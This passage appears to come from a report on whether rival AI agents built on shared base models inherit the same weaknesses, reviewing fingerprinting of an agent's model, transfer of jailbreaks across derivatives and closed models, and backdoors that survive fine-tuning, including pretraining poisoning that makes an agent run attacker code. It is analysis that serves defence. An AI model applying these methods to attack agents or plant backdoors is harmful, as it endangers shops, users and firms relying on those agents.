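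The 2025 shares are also becoming outdated. OpenRouter's volume grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). One week's traffic now exceeds the 100 trillion tokens in the earlier study's title. About half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use are for programming, so its records are better evidence about coding tools than about shopping agents.

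Many firms use several models, and OpenRouter data helps show how much they rely on each one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that accounts send about 79% of their tokens, on average, to the model they use most, so a firm can list a dozen models and still depend mainly on one. However, an account may belong to a single hobbyist. Also, a product that sends only its payment step to a second model would look heavily concentrated on the first, even though its riskiest decisions run on the second.

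### How an outsider can identify the model

An attacker who wants to practise on the model a target uses must first identify it. Sometimes the vendor discloses it. OpenRouter also lists the apps that send each model the most traffic, and *Demand for LLMs* (2025) combines those lists to work out which models each app uses. Not every app allows OpenRouter to display its data.

According to *Invisible Traces* (2025), the usual way to identify an application's model is to prompt the application until it gives the model's name. The answer may be wrong, because a model can invent details about itself. A more careful method, fingerprinting, compares the application's behaviour with the known behaviour of many models. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reviews several such methods. One, called LLMmap, sends eight questions and uses a trained classifier to match the answers to a particular model version. LIDAR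 gives a coding agent specially designed tasks and identifies the model by how the agent solves them. Its tests covered 36 models in two scaffolds, so changing the scaffold does not necessarily hide the model. AgentTrace has the agent copy ambiguous strings into a tool request, then examines how the agent repairs the resulting errors.

All three require giving the agent instructions, which a wholesaler cannot normally do with a shop's buying agent. In another experiment in the review, researchers used the actions and timings that a website had recorded to identify which of 14 models was driving a browsing agent. A wholesaler with his own site could collect the same records whenever an agent visited.

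Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that websites can check, and that ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. These measures let any website, including a dishonest one, identify the product and possibly the model behind it. Six other agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) explains that fingerprinting picks the most likely candidate from a registered set of models, so a method that cannot reject all the candidates will misidentify an unlisted model. LIDAR can flag unlisted models. It is harder to trace a derivative to the model it was built from, which is what the attacker wants to know. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites tests in which methods that use only a model's outputs were less reliable than methods that can inspect its weights, since outputs vary from one run to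 the next. The attacker has no access to the weights of a firm's private derivative, so must rely on its outputs.

An attacker often doesn't need to know which model an agent runs on. If most agents run on three model families, he can test attacks on one popular model from each and publish whatever works. Knowing the exact model matters more when he wants to target a particular firm, or when each attempt is expensive or likely to expose him.

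### How likely two rivals are to share a model

One way to compare these sources is by the chance that two entries picked at random have the same supplier. If the suppliers' shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, this chance is the sum of their squares, with a small correction when the list is as short as 30 agents. An even split gives the lowest chance, so the results for the index below are minimums.

| Population | Shares | Chance that two share a supplier |
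|---|---|---|
| 30 agents in the index | All on three families, evenly split | 31% |
| 30 agents in the index | 25 on three families, five on separate models | 21% |
| New open-model derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Meta 11% | at least 49% |
| OpenRouter's open-model tokens, January 2026 | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2% | at least 17% |

The index is the most relevant population because it consists of finished agents, so a reasonable estimate is that at least a fifth to a third of pairs of prominent general-purpose agents share a model family. The share could be much higher if one family dominates, and the nine agents that let customers choose the model could raise or lower it. There is too little evidence to estimate the share for smaller firms and specialised agents.

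Competing products must share an exact model version less often than they share a model family, but none of these sources measures how often they share a version. Cursor's Composer 2.5 and Cognition's SWE-1.7, for example, share a family but not a version.

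## Experiments on models derived from one base

Attacks developed on Kimi K2.5 will work against Cursor's Composer models only if Kimi's weaknesses survive Cursor's training. Tan and colleagues tested whether weaknesses survive further training in smaller models.

The experiment used eight public chat models, most with about 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families. Each was trained further to make five derivatives: two on general instructions, two on programming and one on mathematics. The attacker wrote jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests with access only to the public model. If the further training had simply broken the models' safety training, the jailbreaks could have seemed to transfer. But without a jailbreak, the same requests almost never worked on either the public models or the derivatives.

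A standard automated attack called GCG adds a string of text to a request and adjusts it until the model begins to comply. GCG attacks built on the public models succeeded on the derivatives in 9.4 to 39.6% of cases, depending on the base. GCG run directly on a derivative's weights succeeded in 29.6 to 70.2% of cases. Attacks built without access to the derivative were thus between a third and a little over half as successful as attacks built with its weights.

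Success rates for other standard attacks varied more widely. AutoDAN, which generates prompts by repeated mutation and selection, succeeded in 2.8% of attempts against derivatives of Llama 2 13B but 78.6% against those of DeepSeek. Tan and colleagues then designed an attack called PGP specifically for transfer, which succeeded in 62.6 to 89.0% of cases.

These rates are shares of all attacks tried. Averaging over the eight bases and dividing by the success rate on the public model gives a rough rate over source successes:

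| Average over eight bases | GCG | PGP |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the public model | 48% | 94.5% |
| Works on the public model and a derivative | 22% | 76% |
| Share of successes on the public model that carry over | 46% | 80% |

PGP is better partly because it works on the public model twice as often. When it does work there, it is also more likely to keep working after further training, but that advantage is smaller than the difference between 22% and 76% suggests.

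A language model judged which attacks succeeded. Two people then read 50 of the successful PGP answers from one Llama 2 derivative and found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 were vague or incomplete. If that sample is typical, requiring specific, usable content would lower PGP's success rates by about a quarter.

### Why the attacks survive

At each layer, a model represents the prompt internally as a long list of numbers. A jailbreak works by moving this representation to a region that does not trigger the model's trained refusal. If further training leaves that region in place, as Tan and colleagues propose, the same jailbreak should work on models derived from the original.

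To test this, they fed jailbreaks to the public model, recorded its internal states, and trained a simple classifier to predict from those states alone which jailbreaks would also work on a derivative. They trained the classifier on results from some derivatives and tested it on another. For Llama 2 7B, its predictions were correct about 75% of the time when it used states from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards. It did about as well on the mathematics model after training only on results from non-mathematics models. The public model's internal states therefore contain information, before any further training, about which jailbreaks will still work afterwards.

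PGP searches for prompts that move the internal state in the direction the classifier associates with transfer. The attacker needs only a few derivatives of his own to train the classifier. PGP succeeded against one Llama 2 derivative in 59% of cases when the classifier was trained on one other derivative, and in 67% when it was trained on three.

Predicting transfer more accurately did not always produce more successful attacks. A more flexible classifier predicted transfer with 82.7% accuracy, but attacks guided by it succeeded only 3% of the time. In the same comparison, the simple classifier was 77.4% accurate, and attacks guided by it succeeded 69% of the time. A classifier can evidently rely on features that accompany transfer without causing it. PGP's success is therefore stronger evidence for the proposed cause than the 75% figure.

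Inheritance is also only part of the explanation, because PGP attacks built on an unrelated base often still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Attacks usually worked better when built on the matching base. Those built on Llama 2 13B succeeded 62% of the time on its own derivative and about 37% of the time, on average, on derivatives of other models. But attacks built on Qwen-7B worked better on a DeepSeek derivative than on Qwen-7B's own derivative. A firm that switches to a derivative from another family may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

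Attacks can also transfer between models derived from the same base. Tan and colleagues built PGP attacks on one Llama 2 derivative and found that they transferred moderately to all the others. An attacker with a copy of one firm's derivative could use it to prepare attacks on a competitor's.

### How much the kind of training matters

Many firms use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In Tan and colleagues' Llama 2 7B derivative, the added weights were about 0.06% of the model's parameters. PGP succeeded on 66 to 85% of attempts against LoRA derivatives, compared with 62 to 83% against otherwise similar derivatives with all their weights retrained. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, also made little difference.

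Preference training, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer, lowered PGP's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the base model. PGP still succeeded in 54 to 76% of cases afterward.

All these derivatives received fairly light further training, with one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 45 minutes on eight processors. Tan and colleagues varied the number of passes and the learning rate for one Llama 2 derivative and found little change in PGP's success. This is some evidence that the result holds under different training settings, but Cursor trained Composer 2 far more heavily, and we cannot tell from these experiments how many of Kimi's weaknesses survived in it.

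The models are also small and old by current standards, although Tan and colleagues did test LoRA derivatives of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, where PGP succeeded in 52 to 64% of cases. They caution that full retraining at that size might remove more of the inherited vulnerability, because LoRA leaves the original weights untouched. Every test used harmful chat requests rather than an agent's actions, so the results apply to buying agents only by analogy.

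Training designed to counter an attack can protect a model from it much more than ordinary business training does. *Snare* (2026) reports that attack strings built on several base models stopped working entirely on versions adapted with LoRA as part of a defence meant to trap such attacks. But the adaptation did not consistently reduce attack success on two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Vicuna 13B. A small change to the weights can therefore sometimes stop a model from inheriting its base model's weakness, but the result gives little reason to expect a firm to make such a change by accident.

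### A secret change to the weights

Existing defences did little against PGP. A filter for unnatural text had no effect because the prompts read naturally enough to pass. The best defence, which retrains the model to disrupt harmful internal states, still let through 48 to 67% of attacks.

Tan and colleagues propose that a firm secretly rearrange the public model's weights before training it further. Their method, PGP-Guard, makes many paired changes that cancel out, such as doubling one weight and halving another that multiplies it, in the parts of the model that relate words to one another. It also reorders units elsewhere. The rearranged model gives the same answers as the original, but its weights differ from those the attacker can study.

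After the usual further training, PGP succeeded in 18 to 31% of cases on derivatives of the four bases in the main comparison, and in 16 to 34% across all eight bases. The protected models remained useful. One derivative solved 29.3% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 28.3% without the defence, while the share of another derivative's Python programs that were valid fell from 83.1% to 80.0%.

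Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected weights could work out an approximate version of the secret. Their defence assumes that no attacker obtains the weights. They also tried guessing the secret at random, ten times for each of three bases. Each guess took about 12 hours of processor time, and the best guesses had an average success rate of only 29.9%. Each firm would still need its own secret, because if a supplier published one rearranged model for everyone, attackers could practise on it.

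The reason the defence works so well is unclear. The rearranged model responds to every prompt exactly as the original does, so it starts with the same weaknesses, and only the later training can remove them. Yet the same mild training leaves most of the weaknesses in place when a firm starts from the ordinary weights. Reordering units should not affect training, since the calculations are the same but in a different order, so the rescaling would have to explain the difference. Other researchers should reproduce the result before firms rely on it.

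### Images, video and graphs

Models that process images can inherit a base model's weaknesses even more strongly than text models do. An attacker can change every pixel slightly, whereas changing a word is a much larger step. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) altered photographs to disrupt CLIP and DINOv2, two models that other products use to turn images into numbers. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and used no information about what the products were for.

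CLIP's accuracy at naming the objects in 1,000 photographs fell to zero. The score of BLIP-2, a caption writer, fell from 1.29 to 0.07 on a standard measure when the researchers attacked its image model. The score of a program that outlines objects using DINOv2 fell from 0.42 to 0.008, where 1 is perfect. In a separate test of matching pictures to text, the altered images caused only 2 to 11% of top matches to fail on models trained separately from the attacked model.

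These products mostly add new parts to a shared image model without retraining it. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked four programs that find and time actions in videos, all built on the public model VideoMAE. Three used VideoMAE's output unchanged, but the fourth, AdaTAD, had trained VideoMAE further.

A simple attack cut AdaTAD's accuracy score from 53 to 21 and the scores of the other three from about 50 to below 9, so further training had given AdaTAD some protection. The strongest version of the researchers' own attack removed most of that protection, cutting AdaTAD's score to about 3 and the others' to below 1.

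Lu and colleagues' mathematics helps explain the difference. To find the most damaging change to a video, an attacker multiplies the slopes of the model's layers, which describe how each layer's output responds to its input. For a public model with m layers, the product is F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₘ. If further training changes the slopes by H₁, H₂, …, Hₘ, the correct product becomes (F₁ + H₁) × (F₂ + H₂) × … × (Fₘ + Hₘ). The two products are equal when every H is zero and generally differ more as the changes in slope grow. To transfer, an attack has to alter the video in ways that still do damage despite this error.

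The wholesaler in the earlier example could alter the photographs in his listings as easily as the text. But the image and video experiments measured errors in labels, captions and timings, not purchases.

Experiments on graph models suggest a limit on inheritance. These models make predictions about networks, such as predicting a paper's subject from the papers it cites. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) attacked six models that convert different kinds of network into one common form. When the attacks changed only what an outsider might control, such as links or text, three of the six models lost at least half of their correct predictions in their worst cases.

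Kumar and Mishra also designed a disturbance on a network of computer science papers and applied it unchanged to a network of medical papers. A disturbance chosen to do the most damage to the first network removed 76% of correct predictions there but only 6% on the second, no better than random noise. One confined to features that the two networks shared removed 51% on the first and 22% on the second. An attacker who wants to reach many targets may therefore have to accept a weaker attack on each. However, this experiment compared two uses of one model, not derivatives belonging to different firms.

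Attempts to make the graph models resistant failed once the attacker knew about the defence. Detecting attacks worked better. A test for unusual internal states separated attacked from normal inputs almost perfectly on two models, but much less well on a third. Such monitoring needs access to these states, which customers of a hosted model usually lack.

### Flaws planted in the base

An attacker who plants a backdoor can design it to survive. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model correctly says that Peru's capital is Lima even when the user suggests Quito. After training on poisoned examples, it agrees with the user's mistake whenever the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:". A tester would have to guess the phrase to notice the backdoor.

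Ordinary backdoors weaken when a firm trains the model further on clean data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the success rate of one common type fell from 100% to 70% after a single round. Several rounds reduced the effectiveness of representative methods by 50 to 70%.

Cui and colleagues also built a backdoor that kept more than 99% of its effectiveness in their tests on Qwen and Llama models. Training adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors. They chose a trigger for which the adjustments that strengthen the backdoor point in much the same direction as those that improve ordinary performance. A firm that trains the model to do its job better therefore unknowingly maintains the backdoor.

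Training for a different job does not reliably remove a backdoor either. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that makes a model reveal its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was further trained to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles correctly 91.55% of the time, almost as well as one trained from a clean base, so a normal performance test would not have detected the backdoor.

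In robot models, whether a backdoor survives later training depends heavily on the attacker's design. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) placed a backdoor in the parts of a model that change least during later training. After users had trained the model on clean data, the backdoor still worked in 95.3% and 91.7% of cases in two sets of simulations and in 79.8% of cases on real robots. The rate for an earlier method was 32 to 39%.

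*The Ripple Effect* (2025) warns that when a firm adapts a backdoored model to a task the attacker did not anticipate, the model may produce strange outputs that arouse suspicion. The paper proposes a way to reduce these side effects, which could also help an attacker hide the backdoor.

The experiment closest to a commercial agent plants the backdoor earlier, in the text from which the base model learns. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes from scratch on text in which 0.1% was poisoned documents. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, in three stages: training on example answers, preference training, and rewards for completing tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

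They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a type of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant in material the agent reads. For each request, they let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once:

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
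| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Models trained without poison never issued the command. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples, and they performed about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

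A success rate of 92.7% over 32 tries could mean an average of only about 8% per try, but the attacker needs the agent to run the command only once.

Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact were far more effective than poisoned sample conversations that showed an agent obeying it, which reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a habit of response more easily than a belief. Such documents are also harder for a developer to filter out, because they look like ordinary technical writing.

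It is less clear whether an outsider could poison a commercial model this way. A developer might train on ten trillion word fragments, so poisoning 0.1% of them would mean supplying ten billion. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, but only with the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of requests, though this result comes from a single training run. Success rose with model size throughout their experiments, but the largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

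Hu and colleagues tested one developer's path from base model to agent, not what happens when several firms further train the same base. If the backdoor survived in rival products, the damage could still depend on each firm's scaffold. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, restricting the agent's permissions and asking a person to confirm risky actions. A firm can use these measures without knowing the trigger, or even that the model has a backdoor.

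## Experiments on separately trained models

An attack developed on one model sometimes works on another that shares no weights with it. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks built on one base model often succeeded on derivatives of another. The board game Go is a cleaner example, because several groups have separately trained programs that play it better than any human.

### A blind spot in Go programs

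Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the opponent learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent had access to the KataGo neural network's evaluation of any position, but not to its weights. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

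The opponent program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it loses to human amateurs. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

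The researchers then matched the same opponent, unchanged, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Those rates are far below 97%, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The opponent was also at a disadvantage because it plans ahead by predicting KataGo's moves, and the other programs played differently.

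One of the researchers, an expert player, did much better after learning the trick from the game records and understanding it, beating both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help at settings that normally defeat top professionals. Other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The weakness was therefore much more widespread than one would infer from the 3.5% and 6.1%. Testing a second target with unchanged attacks can miss a weakness that an attacker could exploit with small adjustments. For example, a wholesaler who understands why a sentence fooled shop A's agent can rewrite it for shop B's.

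KataGo's developer suspected that the rivals shared this blind spot because of their type of neural network, which may have learned to judge whether stones are safe by looking at small areas of the board. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by building a strong Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer. The original opponent, unchanged, won 2.5% of games against the new program. After further training against it, the opponent won 78%, even though the program was searching much further ahead in those games.

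The type of network was therefore not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general. A program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter positions that expose its mistake. The new program learned only from its own games, so it shared no weights or training games with KataGo. The rules of Go and a similar training recipe were enough to produce the same weakness in both programs.

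An attack that beats one model can fail against another from the same training run. One opponent, which tricked the Go program KataGo into ending the game too soon, won more than 99% of games against the latest version when KataGo played without looking ahead. By the end of the opponent's training, it was winning only about 22% of games against an older version of KataGo from the same run, because it had become specialised in the version it practised on.

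### The claim of universal attacks on language models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, the automated attack that Tan and colleagues later used. They built strings of text, called suffixes, on small open models named Vicuna and Guanaco. They then added the suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent them to commercial models, with these success rates:

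| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The suffixes were "universal" in that one string worked for many different requests. They did not work on every model, and nearly all of them failed on Claude 2. The bottom row gives each request up to four chances, and PaLM 2 also got eight tries per prompt, so the middle rows better show how well a single suffix transfers.

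Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT results were due to how Vicuna was trained. Its developers had used ChatGPT's answers as training data, so Vicuna was partly an imitation of one of the targets. They proposed testing this by making similar imitations of other models and checking whether attacks on those models improved.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack on 13 open models. They used a more varied set of requests and a stricter judge, and they subtracted the share of requests that each model answered harmfully without a suffix. Suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco worked to some extent on a few models. On average, though, they did not increase the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling, all of which had received preference training for safety. The journal version, *Investigating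 Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), describes transfer as "poor and inconsistent", although the researchers did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5.

Attacks did not transfer reliably even between Llama 2's 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat models, which come from the same developer. This is poor evidence against a common weakness, because the attack suffixes barely worked even on the models they were built on. Those built on the 13-billion-parameter model raised its own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Tan and colleagues' more effective attack, PGP, succeeded in most attempts on derivatives of both Llama 2 models.

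Some of the variation in transfer may come from the requests used in the tests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer. One of them depends on how a model reacts to the request without the suffix. If some requests are easier to get past every model, any attack will transfer more often on a test set that contains many of them.

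### Why image jailbreaks rarely transferred

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used pictures to try to jailbreak more than 40 models that read both text and images. For each attack, they adjusted a picture's pixels until one model, or a group of eight, answered harmful requests. The picture always worked on the models it was made for and almost never on any other.

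The attacks failed even when the source and target had the same image model or the same language model. A typical model of this kind joins the two with a connector, which converts the image model's output into a form the language model can use.

Attack pictures transferred in part when the two models were nearly identical. In one test, four models started from the same weights, and three of them had extra training data. Another language model scored the answers for how harmful and useful they were. The picture scored about 87.5% on its source model and raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training also weakened the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues built a picture on a model that had seen its training data once. After the same model had seen the data three times, the picture had little effect, scoring about 40% compared with 30% without an attack.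 But pictures built on eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as possible on most targets.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest why text attacks transfer and these pictures do not. Separately trained models may give the same answers while storing information differently. An attack that changes the input can exploit what the models have in common, while one that changes a model's internal numbers depends on where that model stores things.

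Suppose two models each turn a product listing into two internal numbers, "quality" and "price", and report quality as the score. Model 1 stores quality first, and model 2 stores it second. A sentence in the listing that raises quality by 5 raises both scores by 5. But an attacker who adds 5 directly to the first stored number raises the score of model 1 and changes only the price in model 2.

In general, let φ(x) be the first model's internal numbers for an input x, and let w be the weights that turn them into a score, f(x) = w · φ(x). The second model stores Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix that rearranges or mixes the numbers, and it reads them with weights Qᵀw. The two models always give the same score. If an attacker changes the input by δ, both scores become

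(Qᵀw) · Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ)

If he instead adds d to the internal numbers, the first score changes by w · d and the second by w · Qd, which need not be equal. When Q is a random rotation, the strongest attack on the first model is as likely to lower the second model's score as to raise it. The average size of its effect on the second score is about √(2 / πH) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of internal numbers. With H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

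Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in ten image classifiers they trained, which differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the pictures fooled the other classifiers almost as well as the one under attack, but changes to internal numbers mostly failed to fool the others. They also attacked language models by feeding them lists of numbers in place of words, and those attacks rarely worked on another model.

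Finally, they tried text suffixes on 16 models of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues had attacked with pictures. Suffixes built on two of the models succeeded on 0 to 100% of requests on the other 14. There was some sign that suffixes transferred better to models containing the same language model, but little or none that sharing an image model helped.

The explanation is less complete for pictures than for the internal changes, because a picture is also an input, and changes to pictures transferred well between the classifiers. Gupta and colleagues argue that the language model, which produces the harmful answer, receives a picture only as internal numbers from the connector. To the language model, a changed picture would then resemble an internal attack, but the mathematical result does not prove this.

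The result also seems to conflict with the finding that altered photographs ruined CLIP's output and the products built on it. Those photographs only had to make the image model fail, whereas a jailbreak picture must steer a language model towards particular answers. A wholesaler's doctored photograph might therefore cause several shops' agents to misread a product, but a photograph that made them obey a command would probably work only on models closely related to the one the wholesaler practised on.

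### Measuring how similar two models are

These experiments suggest that similar models share more weaknesses, but they don't measure how similar the models are. Angell and colleagues measured this for 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten responses to each prompt from each model, about two million in total.

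The researchers compared two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts whose internal states were closest to it. They counted two models as similar if their lists overlapped.

Here is a small version with four prompts, in which each list contains only the single closest prompt:

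| Prompt | Closest prompt in model A | Closest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Train times | Hotel booking | Hotel booking |
| Hotel booking | Train times | Soup recipe |

Each row gives one link per model, from a prompt to its closest neighbour. The similarity is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one:

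similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B| = 3 / 5 = 0.6

G_A and G_B are the two models' sets of links. The measure depends only on which prompts a model places near one another, not on where it stores its information. Swapping or rotating all of a model's internal numbers doesn't change the measure, so the two models in the quality and price example would count as identical. This makes it suitable for studying text attacks, which can transfer between models that store the same information differently.

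The researchers then measured how well a jailbreak's average strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another, averaging the result over both directions for each pair. Strength predicted success well for every pair of highly similar models and for some dissimilar pairs. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, prediction improved more steadily with similarity.

In this sample, similar pairs of models shared weaknesses, but so did some dissimilar pairs. The weaknesses shared by dissimilar pairs may come from something more general, such as common training text or the ease of particular requests. When prediction is good, an attacker can use results on the source to choose which jailbreaks to try on the target, but not to estimate how many will work. A target that resists almost every jailbreak could still have a high score if the few that worked on it were also among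 the strongest on the source.

The steadier trend among large models comes from only six models, or 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Some of the most similar pairs in the study probably share training data or ancestry, so the comparison alone is not enough to determine whether similarity caused the shared weaknesses or whether both came from a common origin.

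### Imitation as a cause

Angell and colleagues made two unrelated models more similar, much as Zou and colleagues had proposed. They trained a model to imitate a target model from a different family, using the target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests and none of its answers to harmful ones. They also mixed in the imitator's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training.

They did this for three pairs:

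| Target | Imitator |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

Similarity rose quickly in all three. Gemma and Qwen 14B had the largest gain, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the overlap between their lists of closest prompts rose from about 44% to 59%. Chance would produce an overlap of about 1%, so these models from different developers already had much in common before the imitation began.

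Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator worked better on the target than jailbreaks that had been strong on the same model before imitation. This was true of all three pairs, both for the standard set of jailbreaks and for new ones that the researchers built on the imitator. The imitator was still not a reliable stand-in for the target, since transfer of the new jailbreaks from the two Qwen imitators averaged no more than about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

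This is stronger evidence than the comparison of 20 models, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect. Training another copy of the imitator on an unrelated model's answers would show how much of the gain was specific to the target. The experiment measured transfer only from the imitator to the original. A firm that trains its agent on a competitor's outputs would worry about the reverse, where an attacker practises on the competitor's model and then attacks the firm's agent. Transfer in that direction is plausible because the similarity measure is symmetric, but these results don't establish it.

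Imitation may be worse at passing on defences. Meade and colleagues trained a plain version of Llama 2 on answers from the preference-trained chat version. Without attack suffixes, the resulting model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests, averaged over five test sets, almost as few as the original. But models that learned to refuse from examples, like this one, were generally far easier to attack with suffixes than models with preference training. A firm that trains an agent on a careful competitor's answers may therefore get one that passes ordinary safety tests but lacks the competitor's resistance to attack.

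### From open to closed models in 2026

Angell and colleagues studied only open-weight models. Many commercial agents run on models whose weights are private, so an attacker may have to develop attacks on an open model and hope they also work on the private one.

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, tested this on models that were commercially available in spring 2026. They searched for jailbreaks against gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using requests that come at the end of an invented conversation. They took the 40 attacks that had produced the most harmful answers and sent them unchanged to five closed models:

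| Closed model | Developer | Attacks that worked, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 36 (90%) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 28 (70%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 28 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 7 (17.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 6 (15%) |

These rates cover only attacks that succeeded on the source model, and the researchers chose only the strongest attacks. With 40 attacks, chance could also move a rate of 70% by roughly 14 percentage points either way.

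The attacks worked equally often on GPT-5, which comes from the same developer as the source model, and on Google's Gemini, with 28 of 40 succeeding on each. At least 16 must therefore have worked on both (28 + 28 − 40 = 16). Two competing agents could run on models from different companies and still both be vulnerable to at least 40% of these attacks, if their scaffolds did nothing to stop them.

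The Claude models were much more resistant, as Claude 2 had been in 2023. This could be due to their training or to filters that Anthropic places around them, since outsiders can only test the two together in a closed model. In either case, a defence at the target can stop most attacks that would otherwise transfer. The low rates do not show that Claude has few weaknesses of its own, because no one used Claude to develop these attacks.

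### What a shared base adds

Tan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they used the same attack on related and unrelated models. Attacks built on Llama 2 13B were about two thirds more likely to succeed against models with the same base, but attacks built on Qwen-7B had no such advantage. For text attacks, then, sharing a base usually adds to a risk that separately trained models already have.

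The difference is larger for attacks that depend on a model's internal details. Jailbreak images hardly worked except on closely related models, and sometimes failed even on those. Using different base models protects competitors much better against these attacks than against a sentence that any model can read.

A shared base also helps an attacker predict which attacks will work. He can rehearse on a close relative of the target and expect his strongest attacks there to be the best candidates for the target. If he can rehearse only on an unrelated model, success depends heavily on the target's defences, as the gap between Gemini and Claude shows, and he may learn about those only by attacking the target.

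Most of this evidence concerns jailbreaks. A common base may matter even less for the wholesaler's best-seller sentence. That sentence helped the wholesaler about as much on GPT-4o as on Llama-3.3-70B, which comes from a different developer, but far less on Claude Sonnet. A shop that wants protection from the sentence would do better to test models against it than to choose a model simply because its competitors use a different one.

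## Public competitions to attack agents

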